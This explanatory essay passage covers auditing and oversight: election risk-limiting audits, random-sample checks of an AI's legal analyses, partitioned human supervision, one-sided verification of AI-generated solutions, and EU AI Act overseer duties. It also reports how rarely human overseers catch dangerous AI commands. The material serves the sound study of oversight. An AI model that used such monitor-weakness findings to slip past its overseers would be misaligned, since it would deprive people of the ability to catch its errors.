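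Officials could investigate after very few complaints, but then voters who misremember their choices, or who want to discredit the election, could trigger a false alarm. Wallach (2019), however, argues in *On the security of ballot marking devices* that election officials can audit the machines well enough to be confident that they work correctly. Bernhard and colleagues reply that testing can't rule out a misprinting attack, and recommend marking ballots by hand until researchers have shown that voters can reliably check the machines.

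Having fewer people vote by machine would make tampering much easier to detect. In Maryland, where most people mark their ballots by hand, 1.8% of voters used a device. To reverse a 0.5% margin there, an attacker would have to alter a large share of those voters' ballots. If voters caught 6.7% of the altered ballots, 1% of device users would complain. If everyone voted by machine, voters would have to catch more than 80% of the altered ballots to reach the same complaint rate.

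A *risk-limiting audit* deals with a different danger, that the computers miscounted the paper ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a simple version. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot.

Suppose the computers report that the winner received 60% of the votes. To leave some room for error, the audit tests whether the true share is at least 59%:

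1. The officials start with a score of 1.
2. They multiply the score by 1.18 for each ballot that shows a vote for the winner, and by 0.82 for each ballot that shows a vote for somebody else.
3. If the score rises above 9.9, they stop and confirm the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots by hand.

Each multiplier is the chance of drawing that kind of ballot if the winner has 59% of the vote, divided by the chance in a tie. It is 1.18 for a ballot for the winner (0.59 ÷ 0.5) and 0.82 for a ballot for anybody else (0.41 ÷ 0.5). If the first 14 ballots were all for the winner, the score would reach 10.15 and the audit would end.

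This audit has a *risk limit* of 10%, which means that if the reported winner actually lost, there is at most a 10% chance that the audit will end without a full count. The risk limit is not the chance that the result is wrong. On average, officials must read 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the votes, 480 at 55%, and 3,860 at 52%. The total number of votes hardly matters. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where voters cast 13.7 million ballots.

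An ordinary citizen can watch the officials draw the ballots, read each one herself, and do the multiplication by hand. She would need some statistics to understand why the score must reach 9.9, so she still relies on experts for that. The procedure comes much closer to the German court's standard than a certificate from a testing institute does.

With a risk-limiting audit, voters don't have to trust the counting software, but the audit can't detect misprinted ballots. Verified Voting's *What Is A Risk Limiting Audit* (2020) therefore lists, among the requirements for a meaningful audit, a deliberate step in which voters check their paper ballots. Officials must also keep the ballots safe. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost any ballots.

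The manager's company could also use random sampling, by having a lawyer check 59 of the AI's analyses chosen at random. If 5% or more of all the analyses were wrong, the lawyer would have at most a 5% chance of finding no errors. A clean sample would therefore be good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but it would not show which of the unchecked analyses are wrong. The company would have to repeat the audit whenever the AI changed.

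### Making scarce expertise go further

Even a small audit needs someone who can recognise a right answer, but some questions span so many fields that no single expert can. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses specialists' ability to rule out an answer, which they can often do without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that an illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is.

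Suppose a question has four possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one answer at random and ask its specialist whether it is right. If the specialist confirms it, the researchers know the correct answer. If the specialist rejects it, they have excluded one of the three wrong answers, each of which was equally likely to be picked. They then measure how often the AI chose the excluded answer.

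If the AI is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the specialist excluded the answer it chose. If specialists exclude the AI's answer 10% of the time, it must be wrong about 30% of the time, so its accuracy is about 70%. For *K* possible answers, if *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the excluded answer, the formula is

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2),

which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 in this case.

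An exclusion contains less information than a known answer, so the method needs more of them. At 70% accuracy with four options, it takes about 3.9 exclusions to match the precision of one known answer. At 20% accuracy with 16 options, it takes 71. On medical abstracts with a few disease categories, a model's estimated accuracy was 69% using exclusions alone, close to the 70% from known answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where each exclusion contains less information, the estimates were 11% from exclusions and 19% from known answers.

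No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues produced the exclusions from answer keys, so the exclusions were always correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and those mistakes would matter most when the AI is very accurate. If specialists wrongly rejected the right answer 5% of the time but made no other mistakes, an AI with 98% accuracy would appear to be about 93% accurate. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that people could adapt some open-ended problems to this format, such as a software failure where each engineer can say whether her own component caused it.

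Partitioned supervision measures how good an AI is on average, but experts may also need to know which of its solutions to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method, one-sided verification, for AI systems that produce many attempts at a hard problem, most of them wrong. A program filters the attempts before experts see them. Since it might discard a real discovery, the researchers first limit the share of valid solutions it may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, the program should reject as many wrong attempts as possible.

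In their method, one AI model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. A model then examines each alleged error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to make the solution invalid. Separating these steps helps because judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. Debate relies on the same idea.

With a 5% limit on false alarms, the new method left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read, on average, than asking a model to vote repeatedly on the whole solution. Training the model that judges objections increased the reduction to 57%. On research-level problems, voting caught 35.9% of invalid solutions, the new method caught 58.0% and the trained version caught 62.3%. If 10 of 1,000 attempts were valid, an expert would have to read about 68 solutions for each valid one with voting, 45 with the new method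 and 40 with the trained version.

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the rejection cut-off using the same solutions on which they measured the results. All of the tests were in mathematics. In actual research, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI papers that Nie and colleagues examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. The method also helped prove three open conjectures.

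One-sided verification saves experts time but doesn't replace them. The best version still passed 38% of the invalid research-level solutions, so the manager can treat a pass only as a reason to have an expert check the solution, not as approval.

### What the EU requires of overseers

The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. The manager's legal AI would probably not count as one, but a system that screens job applicants would. According to Langer and colleagues, oversight must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

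The developer decides which oversight measures are appropriate and either builds them into the system or describes them in the instructions for the organisation that uses it. That organisation must choose qualified overseers and support them. The overseers must be able to intervene while the system is in use, for example by stopping it or overriding its output. People who use AI privately don't have the organisation's duties. The obligations also don't cover systems that perform only a preparatory task, though the scope of this exception is still unclear.

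These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

One criticism of the law is that it asks for more than people can do. A company could appoint a trained programmer, give her full authority and a stop button, and still find that she catches few dangerous commands. Anthropic's professional testers caught only 13.6% of them. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised, Langer and Sterz argued that an overseer is effective only if she is morally responsible for the outcome, which requires suitable access to the relevant facts. If she cannot realistically spot errors, the duty gives the company somebody to blame without making anyone safer. Seminar participants wrote fiction about such a case, in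 which a border agent's job becomes a formality despite new oversight rules meant to keep a human responsible.

The best reply is that the law places the main duties on companies, not on the individual overseer. If she can't catch the errors that matter, the company may have to redesign the system, divide the work among several people or add other safeguards. On this reading, the criticism shows that many current arrangements would break the law, not that the law is impossible to follow.

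It is uncertain whether courts will read it that way. The Act contains little detail on technical design, and the seminar's legal working group concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine how much oversight is enough. The group also asked whether the Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk settings at all. Technical standards could make the duty more specific. Another working group at the seminar proposed measuring how well overseers detect and override wrong outputs. A standard could require companies to report how often overseers do this, along with the number of false alarms.
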